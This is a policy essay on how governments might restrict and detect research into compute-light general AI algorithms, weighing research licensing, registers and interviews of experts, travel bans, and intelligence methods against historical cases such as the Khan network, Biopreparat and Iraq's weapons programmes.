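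Research Controls, a division of the Technical Body, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and open it to the division's review. They would have to prohibit "banned" research and punish those who did it, and they could not support it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The article permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, provided that it doesn't advance general abilities.

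Research Controls would also move the boundaries as the science changed, and tell researchers who asked where their work fell. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could redraw a boundary at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. Article IX would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and provide a secure way to report a forbidden discovery made by accident. Checks could include interviews with researchers and auditors placed in high-risk organisations.

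Their notes mention brain-inspired AI and connectomics among the fields the coalition might one day restrict. Byrnes favours connectomics on safety grounds, so restricting the whole field could block work he wants done first.

The draft does not settle where restricted research begins. Scher's later paper on verification treats the question as out of scope. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents the draft as a starting point, written by people who are not policy experts and may have made some foolish mistakes.

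### A student and some small games

Suppose a master's student with one gaming chip is studying sample efficiency, or how much experience a program needs to learn. She changes how the program chooses which past moves to learn from. It then masters several simple games from a third of the usual data, and she wants to publish the result.

It is unclear whether Article VIII would cover her work. Games are a specific application, which would exempt her, but researchers use them because they are a convenient test of general learning. Her method might work for everything else or for nothing else. Her stated aim would not settle the question, since both she and her supervisor think of the work as a paper about games. The code checks on large clusters would miss her too, because she does not need one. Scher expects academics and small groups to progress slowly if at all, except perhaps by finding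 a new paradigm, which is the kind of discovery that licensing is meant to catch.

Regulators could not reliably identify research into general learning algorithms by measuring how efficiently programs learn. A standard test gives a program about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero matched or beat a human tester on about half of them. A rule triggered by human-level efficiency on this test would have stopped that project, even though the program could only play Atari games.

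A better check would be to run the student's method, unchanged, on unrelated tasks such as language or controlling a robot arm. If it did well on all of them, she would have to stop and report it. But this test is also how someone would discover a general algorithm. If the licensing office required it from everyone, thousands of students would in effect be searching for one. If the office ran the tests itself, it would be doing the most dangerous part of the research, though it could use isolated machines and let few people see the results.

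### Too broad and too narrow

A narrow definition might cover only projects that openly aim at general intelligence. Few people would need a licence, so officials could examine each application carefully, but the student could publish without one. Laboratories could also avoid the requirement by renaming their projects. Few proposals may reach reviewers when institutions and funding staff decide which projects need review, as with the American committee that saw three proposals in three years.

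A broad definition might cover all work that makes learning more efficient, including the work of the student and most of her field. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, so the office would have far more applicants than any of the biological regimes.

Most of the papers that reviewers flagged would be harmless. NeurIPS received roughly 21,000 papers in 2025. If, for illustration, one in 10,000 contained something dangerous, there would be about two dangerous papers. Reviewers who recognised 90 per cent of the dangerous papers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others would usually catch both, but they would also delay the authors of about 420 harmless papers. They could flag fewer papers, but they would then be more likely to miss the dangerous ones.

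As a compromise, regulators could require quick registration for a broad range of projects, approve them automatically unless something stands out, and require a full licence only for projects that this first check flags. This resembles the American system of attestations and audits. Most researchers could tolerate it, but it would still depend on somebody recognising an important idea in a short description of an ordinary-looking project.

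### Vague rules, protected companies and research abroad

Article VIII relies on words such as "materially" and "dramatically", and researchers who could face prison would want to know what they mean. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to follow. MIRI lists a 2025 paper on the risk of US lawsuits over model licensing and research classification, which it describes as covering the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. Scher and colleagues propose an official body to answer questions about the boundary, which would help if the answers were quick and binding. A case in biology suggests they might be slow. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that firms selling DNA by mail had to start screening orders by function from 13 October, but that the promised guidance had still not appeared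 less than two weeks earlier. Legislators could reduce the problem of vagueness by punishing only clear acts, such as failing to register, lying on a form or ignoring an order to stop.

Licensing can also protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and have former staff in the regulator. They would gain less from the draft agreement than from an ordinary licence, because companies such as OpenAI would have to stop their own frontier research. But they could keep selling existing models, as Scher notes, and a ban on methods that need less computing power would shield those products from new competitors. To limit the companies' influence, an AI office could copy the rules of Britain's embryo authority. By law, its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and such people must make up less than half of the other members. The office would still need experts who could read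 the code, and many of those work for the companies.

Researchers might move abroad, so the draft says the whole world should join. Until then, members would withhold chips from outsiders and could impose sanctions, but these measures would do little to deter a project that needs only ten chips. Clear rules do not always drive scientists away. In 2001 the stem cell researcher Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge because Britain licensed work that the US government was reluctant to fund. But he went where his work was permitted, and an AI researcher refused permission by the coalition could do the same if even one capable country stayed outside.

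A national licence for research into general learning algorithms would work best before anyone discovers one that can train general AI with little computing power, and in the few countries where most of the skilled people live. If a licensed group found such an algorithm and kept it secret, the licence could impose conditions on that group. Once somebody published the method, further research licences would restrain only those who chose to obey them.

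## Oversight of people with rare AI skills

Licensing works only if researchers apply, or if officials recognise a dangerous project from its description. Governments could instead keep track of researchers with rare skills. If only a few thousand people can improve general learning algorithms, officials could learn their names, stay in touch with them, and notice when one of them changed jobs, moved abroad or stopped publishing. This would work even if chips were plentiful. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because there are so few of them.

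Overseeing people with rare AI skills can work only if there are few of them, officials can identify them, and others cannot quickly learn their skills.

### Counting the experts

Scher and colleagues say that "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills to contribute to the research that their draft agreement would restrict. They started from the published lists of contributors to six AI models. Google's Gemini 1.5 had 1,135, Meta's Llama 3 had 559, OpenAI's GPT-5 had 470, and three Chinese models had between 168 and 199 each, for a total of 2,708. Companies such as Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count, so the team raised the total to about 5,000 to cover all the leading companies.

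They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to progress. Their evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute".

Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks companies hope a "medium-sized handful of people" will find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. But Altman also thought that tens or hundreds of thousands of people were probably capable of such work, and that some companies had decided to pursue "a few shiny names".

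Counts of the whole field are higher still. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reports 30,000 active AI researchers in China, based on a large database of scientific publications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States had jobs building AI systems in March 2026. It trained a program to identify job advertisements for such work, then used employee profiles to estimate how many people do it. CSET says its estimate is substantially lower than earlier ones, which also counted people who only use AI in their jobs.

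These figures describe today's AI industry and fit low-compute general AI poorly. Luan was counting people he would trust with expensive hardware, and that trust matters less if ten chips are enough. The contributor lists include many engineers whose skill is running huge clusters, but omit most of the neuroscientists and people who build toy models, who Byrnes thinks are closest to the algorithm. Scher and colleagues accept that work on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

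Before the algorithm was discovered, officials would have a list of several thousand names, and the eventual discoverer might not be on it. If officials knew who had found the algorithm and it was still secret, they would need to follow only the people who had seen it, perhaps a few dozen.

### Paying experts to do something else

The mildest way to influence experts is to offer them other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid weapons scientists for civilian research. A sister centre opened in Kyiv. By its own count, the Moscow centre supported more than 70,000 scientists and technicians on about 2,700 projects,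 worth over $800 million in total. The United States also offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists under a 1992 law.

Some evidence suggests that the money helped. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20 per cent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, but those who had received Western grants were less willing. The survey measured only stated willingness, and grant recipients may have differed from the others to begin with.

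Paying the right people proved difficult. Many recipients worked on the civilian projects part-time and kept their jobs at weapons institutes. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office checked payment records for about 6,450 scientists in a similar Energy Department scheme and found that more than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

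A programme for AI researchers would be affordable but might not attract the best ones. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 billion, less than a fifth of what Meta invested in the data company Scale when it hired Scale's chief executive for its superintelligence team. But Meta was offering some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, according to Altman. The Soviet scientists took modest grants because their government could barely pay them, whereas AI researchers can choose among rich employers.

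This would change if governments adopted something like the draft agreement, which would stop frontier research and leave many of its researchers without work. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre as a model for that situation. Governments could pay these researchers to work on medical AI, for example, or on the safety problems that Byrnes wants solved first. This funding would be most useful in the months after a ban, when thousands of people with the relevant skills would be looking for jobs.

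### Registers and interviews

Officials would use a register to identify whom to watch. Under Article IX of the draft agreement, the coalition's Research Controls division could monitor the jobs of people who had done restricted research or now worked close to it. American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers, and each researcher's own government could send an observer to check that the interviewers behaved properly.

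Interviewing this many people would take a modest staff. If 10,000 researchers each had two one-day interviews a year, there would be 20,000 interview days. An interviewer who worked 200 days a year would cover 200 of them, so the office would need 100 full-time interviewers. The same calculation for the other estimates shows how much depends on who counts as an expert:

| Group on the register | People | Interviewers needed |
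|---|---|---|
| Luan's upper limit for people he would trust with a very large budget | 150 | 2 |
| Researchers at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| Example above | 10,000 | 100 |
| Active AI researchers in China | 30,000 | 300 |
| People attending leading AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| People who build AI systems in the United States | 519,000 | about 5,200 |

The real numbers would be higher. If an American and a Chinese official attended every interview and each spent another day preparing and writing notes, 10,000 researchers would need 400 officials. The officials would have to understand the research well enough to notice an evasive answer, so the office would compete with AI companies to hire the same researchers it was meant to monitor.

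Interviewers can check a researcher's account against papers, code and what colleagues say, but interviews work less well as a test of honesty. In 2003 the US National Research Council examined the use of lie detectors to screen government staff, using a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 honest people. A test set to flag fewer people would flag only about 40 honest people but miss eight of the spies. A skilled interviewer may do better than a lie detector, but most of the researchers who aroused suspicion would probably be innocent, just as most flagged papers would be harmless.

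Interviews would be more useful for learning who had dropped out of sight. If a respected researcher gave up a university post and stopped publishing, and nobody could say where she now worked, officials would have a reason to ask. Researchers would also already know an official to call if they found something alarming, so the government could hear about it early. Both benefits depend on researchers' trust, which would suffer if interviewers treated them as suspects. A full register would also help a hostile state by listing the people most worth recruiting.

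### The Khan network

Identifying experts helps only if someone acts on the information. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Though not a leading designer, he helped to translate technical documents and saw the designs. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported suspicions about Khan to his own superiors. By 1975 Dutch security officials were watching Khan, and that year he was moved to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan in December with knowledge of the designs and of the firms that made the parts.

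According to Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could learn more about what he was doing. A Dutch court sentenced him to four years in prison in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. By then he was running Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western agencies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

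Khan probably would not have been on any short list of the world's best centrifuge designers. The Dutch could have arrested him once they suspected him, but they and their allies had other priorities. Pakistan then protected him for almost 30 years. Governments would also be tempted to leave a suspected AI expert free, because watching him may reveal more than arresting him. A state that benefits from his knowledge has no reason to hand him over.

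A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network was vulnerable because it had to make and ship thousands of precise parts. Someone who took an algorithm for training general AI on ten chips would not need to ship anything, so officials would have to stop them before they left or rely on them not to share what they knew.

### Limits on working for foreign projects

Export rules normally cover goods, software and technical data, including data shared with a laboratory's foreign employees. In October 2022 the United States also restricted what its own people could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security required "US persons" to obtain a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, as well as anyone in the United States. An American living in Shanghai could need a licence even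 to service machines made entirely outside the United States.

In response to the rule, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, immediately told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 Chinese chip companies. They could resign, apply for a licence or give up their citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the chip equipment maker AMEC, was one of them, and by 2025 his company listed him as a Chinese citizen. In October 2023 the agency exempted individuals working for companies headquartered in the United States or close allies, because the rule had affected many people it was not aimed at.

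A similar rule for AI could forbid US persons to help a foreign project on general learning algorithms. The agency took a small step in that direction in May 2025, when it warned that US persons might need a licence to help train AI models that Chinese organisations would use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Extending this to all general AI would be much harder, because officials would again have to decide which learning research was general, whereas the 2022 rule names particular kinds of chip and the factories that make them. An American could also help a foreign project in a single conversation.

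The rule would also reach only part of the field. Stanford HAI, an AI policy and research institute, examined the careers of more than 200 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of those had returned to China. An American rule could not be enforced against most of these people, so it could delay a Chinese project that depended on American advice but could not prevent a project that relied on Chinese researchers alone.

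### Permission to leave the country

China has recently begun to control where its AI experts travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had advised leading founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving the country. Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows* explains that officials were then reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus and later blocked it.

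The restrictions soon extended to founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who need approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the ministry responsible did not reply to questions.

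China also has a published rule that, since 15 September 2026, has allowed the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may thereby endanger the country's industrial or technological security. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the rule sets no time limit for these bans and that officials have issued no guidance on how to apply it. The authorities can also withhold notice of a ban when they think giving it would harm national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country* (2026), fears that people could easily face bans without even the limited protections in the text. China's internet regulator said the rules were for people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers.

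Barnett warns that tracking researchers would fail if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate. A travel ban would fill this gap in the draft agreement by stopping them from moving, but they could still send descriptions of algorithms abroad. China also appears to want to keep its experts for its own AI industry, so a ban can also supply researchers to domestic projects. The Straits Times adds that China's policy may push ambitious engineers to go abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important.

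The United States once tried to hold a scientist until his knowledge was out of date. Tsien Hsue-shen, a Chinese-born rocket expert, had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and had spent most of his career working for the United States. He lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. When he tried to go to China, the government stopped him and kept him under close restrictions until 1955, when it let him leave during negotiations over American prisoners in China. He went on to lead the Chinese missile programme. The delay hardly mattered, because he knew how to build a research programme and teach others.

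### How long the skills stay rare

All these tools weaken as more people acquire the skill. A skill stays rare if it takes years of practice or needs scarce equipment, but a simple algorithm might need neither. If ten people knew the algorithm and everyone who knew it taught one new person every year, more than 10,000 people would know it after ten years. If they each taught one new person every month, it would take ten months. A published paper could spread the method to far more people in a day.

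Between 1964 and 1967, a US nuclear weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years. The knowledge was much less scarce than the people guarding it had hoped, though building the bomb would still have needed plutonium and a large industry.

Software can spread quickly. In October 2017, DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games. Within weeks, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released an open version called Leela Zero. He already knew how to write strong Go programs but lacked DeepMind's hardware, so volunteers lent their computers for the training, which took many months. One experienced person could reproduce the method from the paper, and computing power was the main obstacle. That obstacle would largely disappear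 if general AI could be trained on ten chips.

Skilled people might still be needed for a while after a method is published, because papers often leave out the small choices that make it work and a new learning algorithm might be unreliable at first. Officials could expect this need for skill to protect them for only months or a few years, and the first working code posted publicly would shorten that time.

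AI systems now also do some of the work that used to require experts. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on over half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both companies profit when their systems seem capable, and nobody outside has checked the figures.

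Independent evidence is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Writing and running experiments seems easier to automate than judging which results are worth having. A newcomer with a good idea could already have AI agents do much of the programming that once required a specialist, and so could do more without appearing on a register.

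Barnett thinks restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate research. A government could interview every expert on its list and still miss a student using AI agents to search for better learning rules, who might not need much expertise. Officials would have to watch the agents as well as the people. Registers and interviews are therefore most useful now, while experts still make most of the important decisions, and would be unreliable in ten years.

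### Suspicion by origin

Oversight of people would restrict their freedom in ways that oversight of chips does not. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may limit this right for national security, but only by law and only when necessary. A register would also affect the working lives of people most of whom would have done nothing wrong. An employer might hesitate to hire someone whose next move needed official approval, and a researcher might avoid a promising subject to stay off the list.

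The burden would probably fall unevenly. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from The Economist showing that half the researchers who presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference began their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. American officials who treated a Chinese background as a warning sign would suspect a large part of the field, including many people who had lived and worked in the United States for years.

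A recent US example is the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft that the Justice Department began in November 2018. Many of its cases against academics were instead about failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. In 2021, MIT Technology Review analysed 77 of the cases, which had about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. About a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft. Some cases were still open, so the final share of convictions may be higher.

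Several prominent cases failed. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his links to a Chinese university. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The Justice Department ended the programme the next month. It said it had found no evidence that prejudice drove the cases, but acknowledged that grouping them under one name had fed a harmful perception of bias.

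The campaign also frightened people who were never charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Scientists with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but the same team found that more scientists of Chinese descent had been leaving for China since the campaign began.

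An AI register could reduce this harm by listing people only for the research they do, telling them they are on it, and letting them challenge their inclusion. Interviewers could ask everyone on the list the same questions. These safeguards would also make the register more useful, because a researcher who feels unwelcome may take a job in a country where no friendly agency will know what she is working on.

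## Finding secret projects and sharing the findings between states

A register of experts helps only if the people on it are willing to talk. Someone building a forbidden AI system would lie to an interviewer, and a government building one would keep foreign interviewers out. Finding such projects is a job for intelligence agencies, which can photograph sites from space, recruit informants, intercept messages or break into computers. Satellite photographs work well for finding a large AI project but are little use for finding one that needs ten chips.

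### Traces of large and small projects

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. In a test, one program that searches satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, with outdoor cooling units like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

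At the same rate, ten H100s would draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so no power company would notice.

Purchase records could also miss a small project. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A ten-chip project would need only one in 100,000 of those. It might also use gaming chips, which their analysis leaves out.

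| Trace | Project with 10,000 H100s | Project with ten H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10 megawatts, day and night | 10 kilowatts |
| Buildings and heat | Cooling towers, months of construction | An ordinary air conditioner |
| Chips, at roughly $30,000 each | $300 million, from a few sellers | $300,000, or a rental contract |
| People | Hundreds of researchers, builders and technicians | Perhaps a handful |
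| Messages | Many, over a long period | Few, if the team shares a room |
| Silence in journals | Many known authors stop publishing | A few do, or none |
| Most likely way to find it | Satellites, customs and power records, informants | Informants, hacking, interception, luck |

Even the 10,000-chip limit for large sites is uncertain, because it comes from a single public study and intelligence agencies may do better. A determined state could also do more to hide a site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest it might build underground, pump the heat into a lake or put the data centre inside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

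Intelligence agencies may have been able to locate DeepSeek's hardware, but they had not grasped how well its methods worked. In 2026, The CyberWire reported a US official's claim that the company's Nvidia Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China, were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised senior American officials because it needed far less computing power than its American rivals. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites their surprise as a sign that the agencies had given no warning.

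To find a ten-chip project, an agency would first need a person's name. It could then read that person's messages, trace payments or approach a colleague. Searching everyone's messages instead would flag far more innocent researchers than guilty ones.

### What verification proposals assume

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that states could use to verify one another's compliance with an AI agreement, each of which could in principle detect cheating without the others. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The people-based layers could start soon, but much of the hardware doesn't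 exist yet or still needs testing against determined attempts to cheat.

Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They chose that scale partly to keep governments out of smaller projects, and they track computing power because algorithms and data take up too little space to follow. Sensors could not tell a small job from measurement error, and if only a few people are involved, they may all keep quiet. Chip features and network taps might reveal some small uses, but only on chips that have them and that inspectors know about.

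Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for finding secret projects. A state can use five without its rival's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. Three more require inspectors to enter data centres, chip factories or AI companies, and two depend on reporting devices in the chips. Wasil and colleagues also describe a way to evade each of the first five. For example, a state could keep the organisation small to avoid whistleblowers and use older chips to avoid customs checks. A project that needs only ten chips might be small and use older chips even if it weren't trying to hide.

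Distributed training is also harder to hide at large scale. A cheat could keep every site within the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also limiting each unregistered site to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which in its simulations nearly doubles the cheat's costs and requires five times as many sites. A run on the scale of today's leading models would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one, so somebody would probably reveal the project. A project that needed only ten H100s could use a single legal cluster maintained by one researcher.

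According to the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify rules on large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. But inspectors need to know where to look, and if any office could house a secret project, even an honest government could not show that it had none. Barnett points out that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes, and that rivals would worry about such programmes whether or not they existed.

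### Insiders who might report a project

Suppose, for illustration, that each person on a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4 in OpenAI's list. With that many people, the chance that at least one reports the project within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 per cent. With ten people, it is just under 10 per cent within a year and about 40 per cent over five years. The chance per person would be lower if leaders picked loyal staff and watched them closely, and might be much higher if staff came to fear what they were building.

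Governments can raise the chance of finding secret projects by paying and protecting informants. A US programme for reports of financial fraud gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three people who shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. A share of the fine would give people little reason to report a ten-person project with little money, so an AI programme would need fixed rewards. An informant from another country might also need a visa and a new job.

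Baker and colleagues would let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer had told inspectors, so that they could recognise a lie. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly in person, because an employer could block phone calls and emails. This works for a company that admits it does AI research, but a hidden project would not invite inspectors. Outsiders must therefore be able to report it too, such as a supplier, a former colleague, or a researcher who turned down a strange job offer. Such researchers may be the most useful, since an organiser who approaches several experts cannot be sure that they will all accept or stay silent.

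Existing channels for reporting AI dangers are narrow. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but it covers only developers above its compute threshold. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act, but a worried researcher on a ten-chip project might have no breach to report, because no current law forbids the work. Governments could fix this cheaply by accepting reports about dangerous research whether or not it is illegal.

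### What agencies saw and missed in earlier programmes

In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, looked through Western journals for reactions to his work. He found none, and noticed that the leading researchers on fission had stopped publishing about it. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. He was right about the American project, but Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb research in 1941.

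Flerov worked in a small field where everyone normally published. AI companies already keep many methods secret, so it means little when their staff don't publish. It would mean more if academics who usually post all their results stopped. Even then, if 5 per cent of 10,000 researchers stopped publishing each year for ordinary reasons, such as illness or a new job, officials would have 500 names to check for a secret team of ten. They could narrow the list by looking for people who had worked together and stopped publishing at about the same time.

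The Soviet Union later hid a much larger programme. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its work on them, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Satellites could photograph suspicious buildings but not the work inside them. Western governments learned the programme's real size only after 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. If thousands of people could hide weapons work among ordinary biology for more than 15 years, a few people could hide AI work in an ordinary computer science department.

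Finding a small private AI project would be similar to finding the sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. Its front companies bought chemicals openly, and its members made the nerve agent at a compound near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 they released it in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. Police at first suspected a local man who had called for help. That summer the compound's neighbours complained of fumes, and by November police had found a breakdown product of sarin in the soil there. They were still preparing a raid in March 1995 when Aum attacked the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people. A US Senate inquiry found that American agencies had paid the group almost no attention, although it had an office in New York. An AI project of the same size would be harder to find because it would buy less and would not produce fumes.

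In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, regularly visited declared buildings at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment in others nearby. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's main method used giant magnets. The United States had abandoned this method as inefficient after the 1940s, and few analysts had looked for it. Agencies that expect dangerous AI to come from huge clusters of chips could similarly miss brain-like AI trained with little computing power.

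Twelve years later, American and British agencies made the opposite error. They reported that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, and most of the American agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Having underestimated Iraq before 1991, analysts assumed the worst when evidence was ambiguous. They took aluminium tubes for centrifuge parts, although specialists at the US Energy Department correctly thought the tubes were for rockets.

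Agencies did better with Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Western agencies had followed the site for several years before the American, British and French leaders revealed it on 25 September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant four days earlier, probably because Iranian officials had learned that others knew about it. Images of the tunnels did not show what they were for, and the governments waited until other intelligence convinced them that Iran meant to install about 3,000 centrifuges. An AI project that used ten chips would involve no comparable construction for analysts to start from.

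### Passing intelligence to other states

An agency that shares intelligence with an ally may also reveal how it got the information. If only six people attended a meeting, a report of what they said puts the informant in danger. Allies therefore follow the third-party rule, under which the recipient may not pass intelligence to anyone else without the supplier's consent. Agencies also write shortened versions that leave out the source, so that recipients may share them more widely.

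Protecting intelligence sources makes false reports harder to catch. The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied largely on an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence passed on his reports but would not let the CIA question him. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. Careless sharing can also hurt innocent people. Canadian police gave American officials inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without attaching the usual limits on its use. In 2002 the United States sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him.

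International inspectors can reduce the risk of error because they have evidence of their own. Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked what states declared. After it missed Iraq's secret nuclear program, its governing board confirmed that it could use information from member governments and demand access to undeclared sites. In 1993 the United States showed the board satellite pictures of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea. The agency's own samples already contradicted North Korea's account, so it asked to inspect the site. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1997 agreement gives inspectors wider access in states that choose to join it. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

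This arrangement works less well when states restrict how the agency can use what they share. From 2005, member states gave the agency documents suggesting that Iran had studied how to build a warhead, and by 2011 more than ten states had contributed information. Iran called the material a forgery. Some suppliers did not let the agency give Iran copies, and the agency complained that this kept it from pressing Iran for answers.

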